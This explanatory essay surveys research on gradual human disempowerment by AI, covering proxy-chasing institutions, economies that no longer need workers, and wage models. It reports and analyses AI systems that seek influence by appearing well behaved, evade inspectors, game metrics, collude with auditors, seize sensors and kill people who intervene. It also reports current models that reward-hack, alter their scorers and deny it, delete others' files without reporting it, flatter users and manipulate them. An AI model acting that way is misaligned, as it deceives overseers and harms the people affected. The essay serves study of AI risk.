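# How AI could gradually gain lasting influence over society, and how plausible the scenarios are

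## What it means to lose influence gradually

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states, with no coordinated power grab by artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In researchers' scenarios, people and organisations hand decisions to AI one at a time, usually for sensible reasons, until they can no longer steer the result. Some researchers think humanity could permanently lose control of its future this way. Others expect power to pass to a small group of people instead, or doubt it would get far before somebody stopped it. A few would welcome much of it.

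### Authority and influence

Suppose a state legislator cares about rents. In her first year she writes a bill herself and asks an AI system to check it. The system finds a term that two clauses define differently, and she fixes it. The next year she has less time, so she describes what she wants and the system writes a draft, which she reads closely and edits in places. A few years later she asks the system which housing problem deserves a law and what the law should be, and she introduces the bill it proposes. Throughout this time she has cast every vote herself, and the assembly's rules have not changed.

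Her formal authority, meaning her right under the rules to decide, hasn't changed since her first day, but her influence may have. Influence is the ability to change what would otherwise happen, and one way to gauge hers is to imagine somebody else in her seat, with different convictions but the same habits with the software. In the first year that person would have written a different bill, but by the end the two of them would probably vote for nearly the same text. She can still vote no. Whether she has lost her influence or only stopped using it depends on whether she could still tell a bad bill from a good one, whether anybody on her staff could draft an alternative, and whether she would survive an election after ignoring advice that her opponent follows.

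*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes politicians in roughly this position, who formally decide but ask AI systems what to pass and how to write it. Some legislators already use AI to draft bills. According to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026), Arizona state representative Alexander Kolodin used ChatGPT for part of a 2024 bill on political deepfakes, and Ro Khanna, a member of the US Congress, used it for portions of federal legislation in 2023. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report in which four congressional staffers said AI use was becoming routine in the House. The drafts are often poor. A person who has advised the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into statutory text, told Politico that the office spends longer repairing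 AI drafts than it would spend writing the bills itself. This is weak evidence of lost influence, since human lawyers are evidently still catching the mistakes, but the office has just 78 attorneys, more than half of whom have served less than ten years.

Maggy Krell, a member of the California Assembly, wants to stop the gradual loss of influence before its last stage. Her proposed constitutional amendment would allow AI as a research tool but forbid it to replace human decision-making, and a law that broke the rule would be void. Krell did not explain to NPR how anyone would establish that a machine had made the decision. This would be hard under any such rule, because roll calls record who voted and there is no comparable record of who decided. Legislators also relied on other people to write laws before AI. Staff draft much of the text, and lobbyists sometimes supply whole bills that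 members adopt with few changes. Legislators had therefore already handed to other people some of the influence that AI might take over.

### When delegation is harmless

Delegation means letting an AI system make or carry out a decision that a person used to make. People can delegate without losing influence, as older kinds of delegation show. When an airline pilot switches on the autopilot, she still knows where the aircraft should be going, can see from the instruments whether it is going there, and can take the controls. Someone who hires a lawyer gives up more of the detail, since he may not follow half of what the lawyer argues. But he can still tell the lawyer to settle, get a second opinion, or dismiss the lawyer. He probably gets more of what he wants than he would alone, so by the definition above his influence has grown.

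The pilot and the client are protected by their ability to change the goal, contest the decision and take it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar argument about whole societies. Delegation alone does not permanently disempower them, because humans may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the systems they rely on, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The paper counts humanity as permanently disempowered only if it loses both its meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring that influence. This could happen while people were alive and prosperous.

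These protections can fail separately, and they can fail in practice while still existing formally. A client's right to dismiss his lawyer does little to protect him if every lawyer in town consults the same AI system. In one example from *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, a corporate board tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems, and the share price plummets because the systems had a far better strategy. The board still has the right to overrule them, but cannot use it without hurting the company. In another example, government officials realise that they do not understand the AI systems running key services well enough to change what those systems do.

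Lock-in is researchers' term for a state of affairs that has become very costly or impossible to reverse. The board's situation is very costly to reverse, because the board could change course only by accepting ruin. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described something closer to impossible. He said that once some collective system has become much more powerful than humans, people have no other options to turn to, and the system could also stop them. Over time they lose the ability to roll the changes back, because almost all the "people" doing anything in the world don't want the changes reversed. Christiano put "people" in quotation marks, presumably because most of those actors would by then be machines.

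### One person, an organisation, a society

People can lose influence over their own choices, over the decisions of an organisation they belong to, or over the direction of a whole society. Losing it at one level does not necessarily mean losing it at the others. A man who lets an AI system plan his meals and holidays has perhaps given up some say over his own life, but his city is unaffected. A legislator who follows an AI system's advice on every bill changes little, because her colleagues can outvote her. If most of them consult the same system, the assembly may no longer control its decisions, and if the courts, newspapers and voters consult it too, people may no longer control the society's direction. A society could also drift in a direction that none of its people or firms chose, even though they are all content with their own choices.

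Distinguishing two uses of the word "alignment" makes that case clearer. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users want. An institution, such as an economy, culture or state, is aligned to the degree that it produces what people want. Suppose the legislator asks the AI system for bills that will get her re-elected, and it supplies them. Her colleagues do the same. The assembly now passes laws that poll well, while rents keep rising. The institution has become less aligned even though no AI system has disobeyed anyone.

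Or suppose the company selling the drafting system can adjust what it recommends. Then a handful of managers may have more say over housing law than the assembly does. This is power concentration, in which a small group gains most of the influence that others lose. The voting record would look the same in either case, but the remedies would be quite different.

### The contrast with sudden takeover

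The better-known warnings about AI concern a sudden takeover, in which AI systems seize control by force or deception and people who could have stopped them shortly before no longer can. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the reasoning behind many of these warnings in *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI. They argue that AI progress will not stop at human ability, that systems far beyond it are very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected result of building them with anything like current methods is human extinction.

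A gradual scenario needs no such adversary. Every step may be lawful and voluntary, and may leave the person who takes it better off the next day. Kulveit and colleagues argue that disempowerment could happen without any coordinated power-seeking by AI. A test that catches deceptive systems before release would be valuable against a takeover but would do almost nothing for the legislator, because her system does what she asks. 80,000 Hours likewise treats the gradual danger as one that could remain even if developers prevented AI systems from scheming against people.

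Some writers think that the obstacles to a sudden AI takeover could contribute to a gradual loss of influence. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) argues that today's AI agents are capable but unreliable, and that this gap protects against an acute takeover for now. Skorburg expects the gap to close eventually, mostly through rebuilding human work around what AI can do. The model is Waymo, the driverless taxi company, which began in a fenced-off part of suburban Phoenix with new roads on a grid and predictable sunshine, and used the experience to improve its cars. This rebuilding worries Skorburg more than any AI rebellion. The argument draws on one industry, and office work may not change the way taxis did, but it explains how someone can think an AI takeover is unlikely and still expect a slower harm.

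### How the idea developed

The idea of gradual loss predates current AI systems. *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, sorts the ways humanity could lose its future into four classes. "Bangs" are relatively sudden extinctions. In a "crunch", people survive but can never develop much further, and in a "shriek", they develop further but achieve only a sliver of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a civilisation evolves gradually but irrevocably until the things we value have disappeared or almost disappeared. Bostrom's main example of a whimper was evolutionary competition that erodes human values. He warned that such a process might be impossible to halt once it had begun, so near-term choices could matter even if the ending was very far off. He placed his AI scenarios in other classes, with a badly programmed superintelligence among the bangs and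 a small group that rules the world through the first superintelligence among the shrieks.

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander describes how humans could gradually lose influence through automation. He called the essay loosely inspired by the philosopher Nick Land. His example begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with an algorithm, then its workers with robots, then its chief executive with a superintelligent program, and each replacement increases profits. An automated investment fund buys its shares, and its customers become other automated companies. If this happens everywhere, algorithm-run banks lend to algorithm-run firms that sell to one another, and the economy grows enormously without serving anyone.

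Alexander himself objected that companies arise to satisfy some human demand, however indirectly, and that every company ultimately belongs to human investors. He could imagine the economy leaving people out only by accident, for instance if a hundred layers of companies separated a mine from any human customer and each layer strayed slightly from what the next one wanted. He also didn't expect this future, because he thought superintelligence would probably emerge suddenly from a laboratory before anybody had time to build an economy around it. That reason for doubt looks weaker than it did in 2016, now that congressional staff are using commercial chatbots to draft bills.

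In *What failure looks like* (March 2019), Christiano expected a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which AI systems pursue what is easy to measure. He thought failure would probably not take the stereotyped form of a powerful, malicious system taking its creators by surprise. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues focused instead on the institutions around AI systems. They argued that these institutions have served people largely because they needed people's participation.

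The general public came to the debate late. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic that September, after a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, when millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. Within six weeks, CBS News covered the gradual scenario in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, published on 19 October 2026.

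### What divides the positions

Agreeing on these terms does not settle most of the dispute. An important question is whether the danger requires misaligned AI. If it does, developers can remove it by learning to build systems that reliably do what people want. If obedient systems are enough to produce it, as in the case of the assembly that legislates for the polls, the political problem will remain even after developers solve the technical one.

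Researchers also disagree about who would gain the influence that people lose. It might go to the AI systems themselves, to the few people who own and direct them, or, as in Alexander's economy, to nobody in particular.

Kulveit and colleagues expect that, under competition, decision-makers who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually be replaced by those who do not. The legislator's opponent may well campaign with better software than hers. But if two-thirds of both chambers and then the voters approved a rule such as Krell's, it would bind every member at once, and nobody would lose an election by obeying it. Whether competition forces delegation depends on how often people can agree on such rules and enforce them, both within and between countries.

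The loss of influence might go unnoticed until it is too late. Early adopters of AI experience success, as 80,000 Hours points out, and people rarely investigate a success. Noticing might not be enough. The legislator could stop using her system tomorrow, but an assembly full of members who never learned to write a law would need years to recover. The law professor Ryan Calo raised that prospect with NPR. A society in the same condition might have no one left to teach the missing skills.

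Finally, some people would not regard the outcome as bad. Hardly anyone defends absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure even basic needs. 80,000 Hours is more open to relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but have less and less influence over society. It suggests that people might flourish in a society that benevolent AI systems manage expertly, or might one day choose to leave the future to AI systems that they consider worthy descendants. It worries about a handover that nobody intended and few would endorse. People who value influence for its own sake will object even to the well-managed society, so evidence that its residents are content will not settle the disagreement.

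## AI systems that pursue what is easy to measure

In the first part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano argued that AI would improve societies' pursuit of proxies far more than their pursuit of the goals behind them. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure, such as reported crime for actual crime. Similarly, an assembly whose laws poll well while rents keep rising has an accurate measure of its popularity but a poor measure of what its voters need.

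### The argument from measurement

Suppose a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice. It can try many messages, see which ones work on people like Bob, and send more of those. The results are quick and undisputed. But suppose a friend wants to help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, which depends on whether her victory would help create the kind of society he wants. The friend can't test that over and over. The answer takes years to arrive, and people will disagree about it even then. To advise Bob well, the friend has to understand the situation and why the advice would benefit him.

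Christiano gives this example and others like it. It is easier to raise people's reported satisfaction with life than to help them live well, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their control over resources. Institutions already tend to favour goals they can measure. Machine learning, the method behind current AI systems, strengthens that tendency because a computer searches through vast numbers of possible actions and keeps those that score well. Christiano expects human reasoning about the future to grow weaker and weaker compared with this kind of search, until easily measured goals determine society's direction.

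The argument depends mostly on this step, which is open to doubt. AI systems can also explain a bill to Bob, check Alice's record and point out where his own views conflict. If they help him think as much as they help campaigns persuade him, the gap need not widen. But developers who want to train a good adviser must score its advice somehow. Bob's own rating would be another proxy, and the chatbot he rates highest may be one that makes his decisions for him.

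Proxies work well at first. Profit, for example, is a fair measure of value to customers as long as the easiest way to raise it is to sell people something they want. A powerful enough search for profit will find other ways, including what Christiano lists as manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. In his account, investors still own the companies and some try to use their profits to change the world, but the advisers around them manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

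### A police force that lowers reported crime

Christiano also briefly applies the argument to law enforcement. In his example, a police force reduces complaints and raises the public's reported sense of security, but eventually does so by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. The steps in between might go as follows.

Suppose a city buys an AI system to plan police patrols and judges it by the number of burglaries that residents report. In the first year, the system sends officers to the right streets, and both burglaries and reports fall. Later, when changing patrols no longer helps much, the system tries changing the online form for reporting a burglary. A longer form brings in fewer reports, so the system keeps it. Nobody in the department meant to discourage victims from reporting, and the police chief cannot tell from the dashboard that this second drop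 in reports does not reflect a drop in burglaries.

People can still repair the proxy at this stage. A councillor notices that insurance claims have not fallen, so the city shortens the form and adds a survey that asks residents how safe they feel. The survey then becomes a target too, because residents feel safer if they get a soothing message after a break-in and hear less about break-ins elsewhere. To design the next repair, somebody has to understand the system well enough to guess what it will exploit next. Christiano expects this to become too difficult for human reasoning eventually. The city would then buy a second AI system to find faults in the first, and would have to judge that system by something measurable too, perhaps the number of policing scandals in the press.

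People may never all agree that the police have failed. Christiano expects many to have a vague sense that something has gone wrong and to support reforms that are mostly badly aimed. He expects educated people to disagree honestly about whether things are going well, because people will be getting richer for a while. Some states may stop the process, but he expects them to fall behind economically and militarily. He also concedes that in the short term the problem looks much like corporate lobbying or officials serving themselves. Whether people could respond in time is therefore a separate question from whether the proxies fail.

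The example also shows a weakness in the argument. Burglary victims know they have been burgled, insurers count claims for their own reasons, and an opposition candidate gains by publicising any mismatch. To keep the deception going, AI systems would have to corrupt all of these sources or overwhelm the people who compare them. That is hard to believe for burglary, but easier to believe for a question with no independent count, such as whether this year's education law will leave the country better off in thirty years.

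### Why influence-seeking could survive training

Nothing so far requires an AI system with aims of its own. The patrol system lowers reported burglaries because the city asked it to. In the second part of his post, Christiano adds influence-seeking, meaning behaviour that tends to preserve or expand a system's own influence, whatever its task. His examples from outside computing are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. He meant influence broadly, and in the comments under the post he gave control of the military as a central example.

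Developers train a system by repeatedly scoring what it does and adjusting it towards whatever scored well. They see the score but often cannot see what produced it. Imagine two versions of the patrol system. One plans patrols well because its goal is to reduce burglary. The other has an unrelated goal that it could pursue better with more influence, and it has learned that cities keep and expand systems that plan patrols well. Both produce good plans and get high scores, so training gives the developers no reason to prefer the first.

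Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce the second kind. He worried that many different goals could lead a capable system to seek influence, whereas the goal its developers intend is a narrow target. He found reassurance in the fact that training changes a working system a little at a time, rather than drawing systems at random from everything possible. The system might therefore come to do roughly the right thing early on, before it is capable enough to score well by seeking influence.

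But he added that if a system still understood its goal imperfectly when it became sophisticated, seeking slightly more influence could raise its score as much as understanding the goal slightly better. On balance, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried very hard to prevent it.

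Influence-seeking would be hard to remove from AI systems once present. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem well behaved, seeming well behaved becomes the best way to gain influence, and careless testing makes this worse. Human inspectors can suppress influence-seeking only while they understand more than the systems they inspect. Automated inspectors would be products of the same kind of training and might seek influence too. Christiano thought the process could end in a cascade of automation failures, but early on such systems would mostly make themselves useful, for instance by offering reasonable policy advice so that more people consult them. A legislator whose drafting software gave her good advice could not tell from the advice alone whether the software was seeking influence.

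### Two stories about whole economies

Two stories from 2021 extend these problems to entire economies. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) begins with software that reads a company's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Soon the software manages the staff directly. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it. The most automated companies then trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction and utilities, until they can operate without any outside firm. Critch calls this network the production web.

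In this scenario, the companies' human workers leave with very generous retirement packages. The public gets plentiful cheap goods, which makes harm nearly impossible to prove in court, because the test in competition law is whether consumers are better off. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everybody agrees that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, people depend on the companies' facilities for basic needs and cannot get past the defences around them. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humans die out.

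Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers. In another version, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the production web and their economies boom, so stricter countries relax theirs too or become less significant. Both versions end the same way as the original. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the idea, explains that market roles, such as producer and consumer, account for the outcome better than any particular firm's choices.

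In the production web, companies keep automating because competition rewards whichever company automates next. Critch concludes that even if people aligned or shut down one AI system or company, the process would continue through the others. He wants researchers to work on reducing competitive pressure as well as making each system safe.

One objection is that misaligned AI systems cause the damage and competition only speeds it up. A company whose AI system reliably did what its shareholders wanted could automate as fully and trade as fast as its rivals, but its shareholders would be unlikely to tell it to use up the water they drink. The objection is strong where owners can see what their company does and are themselves harmed by it. It is weaker for a shared resource such as an aquifer. Each company's shareholders might want all companies to spare the aquifer yet still profit when their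 own company pumps from it, and making the AI systems more obedient would not resolve this conflict.

Christiano published his own story in April 2021, soon after Critch's, and noted how similar the two were. He assumed that society handles AI more competently than he expected, and that alignment is somewhat harder than he expected. In the story, AI systems run factories, investment funds and arms procurement, and people judge them by results because they can no longer follow the systems' reasoning. Early failures are easy to spot. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones that let the enemy take a city corrupt its outgoing communications so that everything looks fine.

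The patrol system's history repeats itself on a global scale, even though the people in charge are competent and fix each of these problems sensibly. They penalise systems for fraud that comes to light later, audit the auditors, and install so many cameras that no single one matters. People become healthier and happier by every measure they have. But the same fixes also train the whole system to make sure that nobody reports trouble. Watchdogs can always produce an alarming story, so people can no longer tell real warnings from false ones. For a long time people can still shut everything down, but no country can do so alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. Eventually machines take over the sensors and stop or kill the humans who try to intervene.

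### Control of the armed forces

Christiano describes how people lose control in much more detail than he describes their situation afterwards. Carl Shulman, who also writes about risks from advanced AI, objected to this in the comments on Christiano's 2019 post. He thought the wording misled readers into picturing a future without robot armies. If AI systems with bad goals come to run society, he argued, they will also control or build the military force that matters, and humanity could not regain its position even if it united. As evidence, he cited a Vox article whose author had taken the first scenario to mean that humans become irrelevant and had missed the seizure of power that follows.

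Christiano agreed that his post had miscommunicated the end state and that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement, but he defended leaving armies out of the first part. He thought developers could probably build systems that really do avoid killing people, for instance by training them to act in ways that people would find acceptable on video. The videos would still look fine after society had gone badly off course. He regarded such fixes as obviously inadequate, but readers who worry mainly about killer robots may settle for them. He was more explicit about force by late 2021, when he told Daniel Filan in an AXRP interview that without great care AI systems would end up running most of the militaries that mattered. Even so, he expected humans not to push back very hard. He compared them to a rich man who gives orders to his subordinates and can never find out why nothing happens.

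Shulman also doubted that a half-controlled society could last, an objection that threatens the gradual scenario more directly. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI systems would immediately use them to build better ones and to undo harms such as social media feeds that manipulate users for clicks. If people had lost the power to undo such harms, they would go on to lose nearly everything. The exception he could imagine was a world in which AI systems had taken over some countries while humans still controlled others.

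Christiano largely agreed about the speed. He said the period in which people could still act might look brief to an onlooker, and that a robot takeover might follow within about a year. On that timeline, his slow catastrophe would be slow only compared with an overnight coup. His argument does not explain why the process would stop halfway, leaving a society that stays prosperous for generations while people steer it less and less.

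### Cheating by current systems

Both parts of Christiano's argument assume that training on a score can produce systems that pursue the score at the expense of its purpose. Researchers can check this directly because current AI systems do it. In what researchers call reward hacking, a system exploits a flaw in the scoring to get a high mark without doing the job. NIST, the US standards agency, says developers must design training tasks carefully to stop models from settling on unintended solutions of this kind.

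In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published results for 20 models on a test of how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

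The estimates are rough: Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. But a margin of that size cannot explain the gap between 0.8% and 50.9%, so evidently training a capable system does not have to produce frequent cheating. Still, the problem is not confined to a few products. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer chains of tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found cheating rates as low as 0%.

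A low score on a cheating test is reassuring about the danger of systems that ignore their instructions, but much less so about slow social drift. Gray Swan can count cheats because its researchers know what an honest solution looks like, whereas Christiano was most worried about tasks where nobody knows. His first scenario doesn't require cheating. If a patrol system is told to minimise reported burglaries and openly lengthens the reporting form, it has followed its instructions and could score 0% on the test while the city loses track of how much crime it has.

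The results bear more closely on influence-seeking, where the question is whether training teaches a narrow trick or a general tendency. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models that altered the code that scored them but disavowed such cheating when asked. The models evidently had the information that users did not want this. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that in 72% of the cheating episodes in Thaman's study, the model wrote a rationale, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

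*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) offers an explanation close to Christiano's. Working out what the grader wants is a reliable way to score well under almost any scoring rule, so training may turn it into a general drive to please graders. The paper cites work on OpenAI's o3, which found that the model reasoned about its grader more as training went on. However, a system driven only to please graders would have no use for influence unless influence got it better grades.

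Experiments have given mixed results on whether cheating spreads to new situations. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained on harmless cheating also cheated when this required causing serious harm and evading oversight, although the models may have recognised that they were being tested. Faisal describes August research by Anthropic with a similar result. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, found cheating harder to produce than expected. The researchers suspect that the Qwen 3 models they trained tend not to carry the habit from one problem to the next. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily. The tendency seems to depend on the model, which fits Christiano's uncertainty better than his fear or his reassurance.

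Outside the laboratory, reward hacking makes up a small share of the problems users report. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving AI agents. An AI classifier labelled 6% of them as reward hacking and 43% as overeagerness. Nearly four-fifths of the incidents did negligible or minor harm. The collection includes only problems that users noticed and thought worth posting, so it would miss failures that left everyone satisfied.

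Other tests are closer to Bob's problem because they examine how AI systems treat the people they talk to. Gray Swan also tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dark patterns (manipulative tactics). Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 18.6% on reward hacking, 17.0% on sycophancy and 30.7% on dark patterns, though the scales may not be comparable. A model that manipulates the person it advises does on a small scale what Christiano feared from whole institutions, and that person is badly placed to notice.

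## Institutions that no longer depend on people

The patrol system went wrong because the city gave it a poor measure of success. In a January 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could end institutions' need for people, a danger that would remain even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July.

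### Six claims

A factory owner might pay for a clinic because sick workers cannot run her machines and her workers would strike if she closed it. If robots take over the machines, she no longer needs healthy workers, and a strike would no longer hurt her business. The clinic then depends on her goodwill, or on a law that somebody else has to enforce.

Kulveit and colleagues extend this kind of reasoning to whole societies in six claims. The first is that today's large institutions are fairly well aligned with people, though nothing guarantees that they will stay so. The second is that this alignment has two sources. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate acts such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. Implicit alignment comes from the institutions' need for human labour and thought, and people easily overlook it because they have never lived without it.

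The argument depends mostly on the third claim, that implicit alignment fades as institutions come to need people less. Explicit alignment weakens too, because a threat to stop working is effective only while somebody wants the work. The fourth claim, which is closer to Christiano's worry about proxies, is that where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI systems will collect the rewards more efficiently than people do. The fifth is that problems spread between institutions, as when a company turns its profits into political influence. Finally, if all institutions drift in the same direction, people would probably lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the worst case to keep themselves alive.

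An institution's need for people has never guaranteed them decent treatment. Slave plantations, for example, depended entirely on their workers. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that past societies have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, but they argue that because those societies still relied on people, people kept some influence, and systems that failed to meet basic needs eventually fell. The third claim is therefore most plausible if it means that dependence limits how badly an institution can treat people in the long run. How well the institution treats them depends on much else, including whether they are free to leave.

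### The economy

A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and she has money to spend because she is paid for her own work. Kulveit and colleagues use this example to explain why the economy seems so helpful. They report that in the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People therefore do most of the work and create most of the demand. If AI systems did the work, companies would no longer pay most of their income to workers, and households would have less to spend unless they got money some other way. AI systems might also take over many decisions about what to buy and where to invest.

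The paper's description of labour's share of income as "remarkably stable" for over a century is too strong. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) cites official US data in which the share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. The fall doesn't refute the argument, and may even suggest that the tie between the economy and workers was loosening before capable AI existed. But American wages grew over the long run, so a falling share does not by itself make workers poorer. If households spend 70% of GDP while labour earns 60%, as in the first paper's figures, some of their spending must already come from sources other than wages, such as pensions, dividends, benefits and borrowing.

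Workers who lost their jobs to earlier machines could usually move to more complex work. Calculators took over arithmetic, for example, but people still decided what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may eventually make such decisions better than people do, and they expect competition to then push companies to replace workers. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers also owe human workers minimum wages, safety measures and social contributions, but have few comparable obligations when they use AI. If workers and students expect software to do accountants' jobs, fewer of them will train as accountants, which will give companies another reason to buy the software.

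### Richer people with a smaller share

What the paper calls relative disempowerment could happen even while everybody's income rises. Suppose people receive all the income in an economy today. Their income grows by 2% a year, while the whole economy grows by 10% a year because AI systems run and direct a growing part of it. After 30 years people are 81% richer, but the economy is more than 17 times as large, so their share of income has fallen from 100% to about 10%.

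Nobody in this example has had a bad year, and growth has been strong throughout. But producers who once had to please people to sell anything now make only a tenth of their sales to them. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy eventually devoted almost entirely to AI operations, such as building vast computing infrastructure for purposes that mean nothing to humans. People could still live comfortably on investments or state payments.

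The same numbers can lead to absolute disempowerment if people need something in fixed supply. Suppose the 81% gain refers only to goods that machines can produce in any quantity, and the price of land rises as fast as the economy. For a household that initially spends a quarter of its income on renting land, the rent would take its whole income in the nineteenth year and more than twice its income by year 30. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to outbid people for energy and raw materials in the same way, and markets to stop supplying resource-heavy goods that only people want. Entertainment might stay cheap. A household that owned its land would avoid the rising rent, but it could still be taxed on the land's new value.

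### Wages when machines can do everything

Economists have recently modelled how full automation would affect wages, and some of their results are more optimistic than the paper's. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) considers an economy with artificial general intelligence, defined as the ability to do every kind of valuable work with computing power. Some work, such as producing energy or delivering goods, must expand for the economy to keep growing. Restrepo calls this bottleneck work. Other work, such as hospitality or live performance, is not essential to growth. In the long run, machines do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, and some of the other work may still be done only by people.

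In this economy, a worker is worth at most the computing power needed to replace her. Her wage stays above zero because computing power always has other uses and so always has a price. But the amount needed to replace her stays the same while the total supply keeps growing, so labour's share of income tends towards zero. Restrepo puts the computing power of a human brain at roughly 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that of all the world's computers at about 10²¹. On those figures, eight billion brains still have thousands to millions of times as much computing power as the machines. The machines' total computing power would have to double 13 to 23 times to match them, at which point labour could earn at most half of all income. Restrepo also cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second, which would make labour's share negligible.

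Restrepo nonetheless proves that total wages never fall below their level before AI. If 1% of workers moved to an enclave and worked exactly as they did before AI, they would produce as much as they used to. If the AI economy had been paying them less than that, their work had been adding less to its output, so the move would increase total output. But a competitive economy already allocates workers to maximize output, so it must have been paying them at least their old wage.

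The proof assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that if land or energy is scarce too, the enclave has to bid against the AI economy for it, and total wages could fall. He thinks the damage would be limited because AI would help to expand the supply of energy and land, and because the combined total of wages and income from land would still rise. But a rise in that total would not help tenants who own no land if their wages fell.

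Kulveit and colleagues include a graph in which wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. In Restrepo's model, the path of wages depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, total wages rise smoothly. If the limit is knowing how to automate a job, workers who are still irreplaceable can earn large premiums until somebody finds out how to replace them, and then their wages drop suddenly. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, call the result a "possible — and radical — future".

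Wages can also rise during partial automation even as labour's share falls. The average wage equals labour's share multiplied by output per worker. If the share falls from 60% to 50%, wages still rise as long as output per worker grows by more than 20%. Autor and Kausik estimate that labour's share is higher than the level that would maximise wages in the United States and 11 other rich countries, and that its decline produced about 16% of American wage growth between 1954 and 2019. Their theorem does not imply that this will continue. Below the wage-maximising share, further falls reduce wages, and companies that raise profits through market power can lower wages directly. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a similar result with a model of AI and an ageing population. In its main calculations, wages rise while labour's share falls, but wages fall if AI becomes a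 perfect substitute for workers.

Labour's share of income need not reach zero if some work still requires people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that machines can never do some essential physical task. Labour then keeps a fixed share of income equal to the weight of physical work in the economy, so a weight of 30% would leave workers with 30%. This result fails if engineers learn to automate the task with any finite amount of computing power, however large, because the available computing power will eventually grow enough to do it.

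Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) considers goods that people value because a human provides them. Someone with a warehouse full of cars and clothes who liked music even slightly would rather have a concert ticket than a second warehouse. If machines made everything else abundant, spending could shift towards human performers until labour earned nearly all income. The essay argues that this is unlikely. Land and historical artefacts would stay scarce too, and a human concert takes up an evening that people could spend on something better. Inventors also keep creating new things to buy. Coca-Cola Original's share of US soda sales has fallen from over half in 1940 to under a fifth, as rivals brought out new drinks. A taste for human work would probably slow the fall in labour's share of income but not reverse it.

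Even if performers earned good money, they would have little power to bargain over anything else. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in his future economy "we would not be missed". A strike by singers would sadden people but wouldn't interrupt essential services such as electricity. The economic models therefore give a more optimistic picture of incomes than Kulveit and colleagues do, but they are largely consistent with the third claim, that people would lose their leverage.

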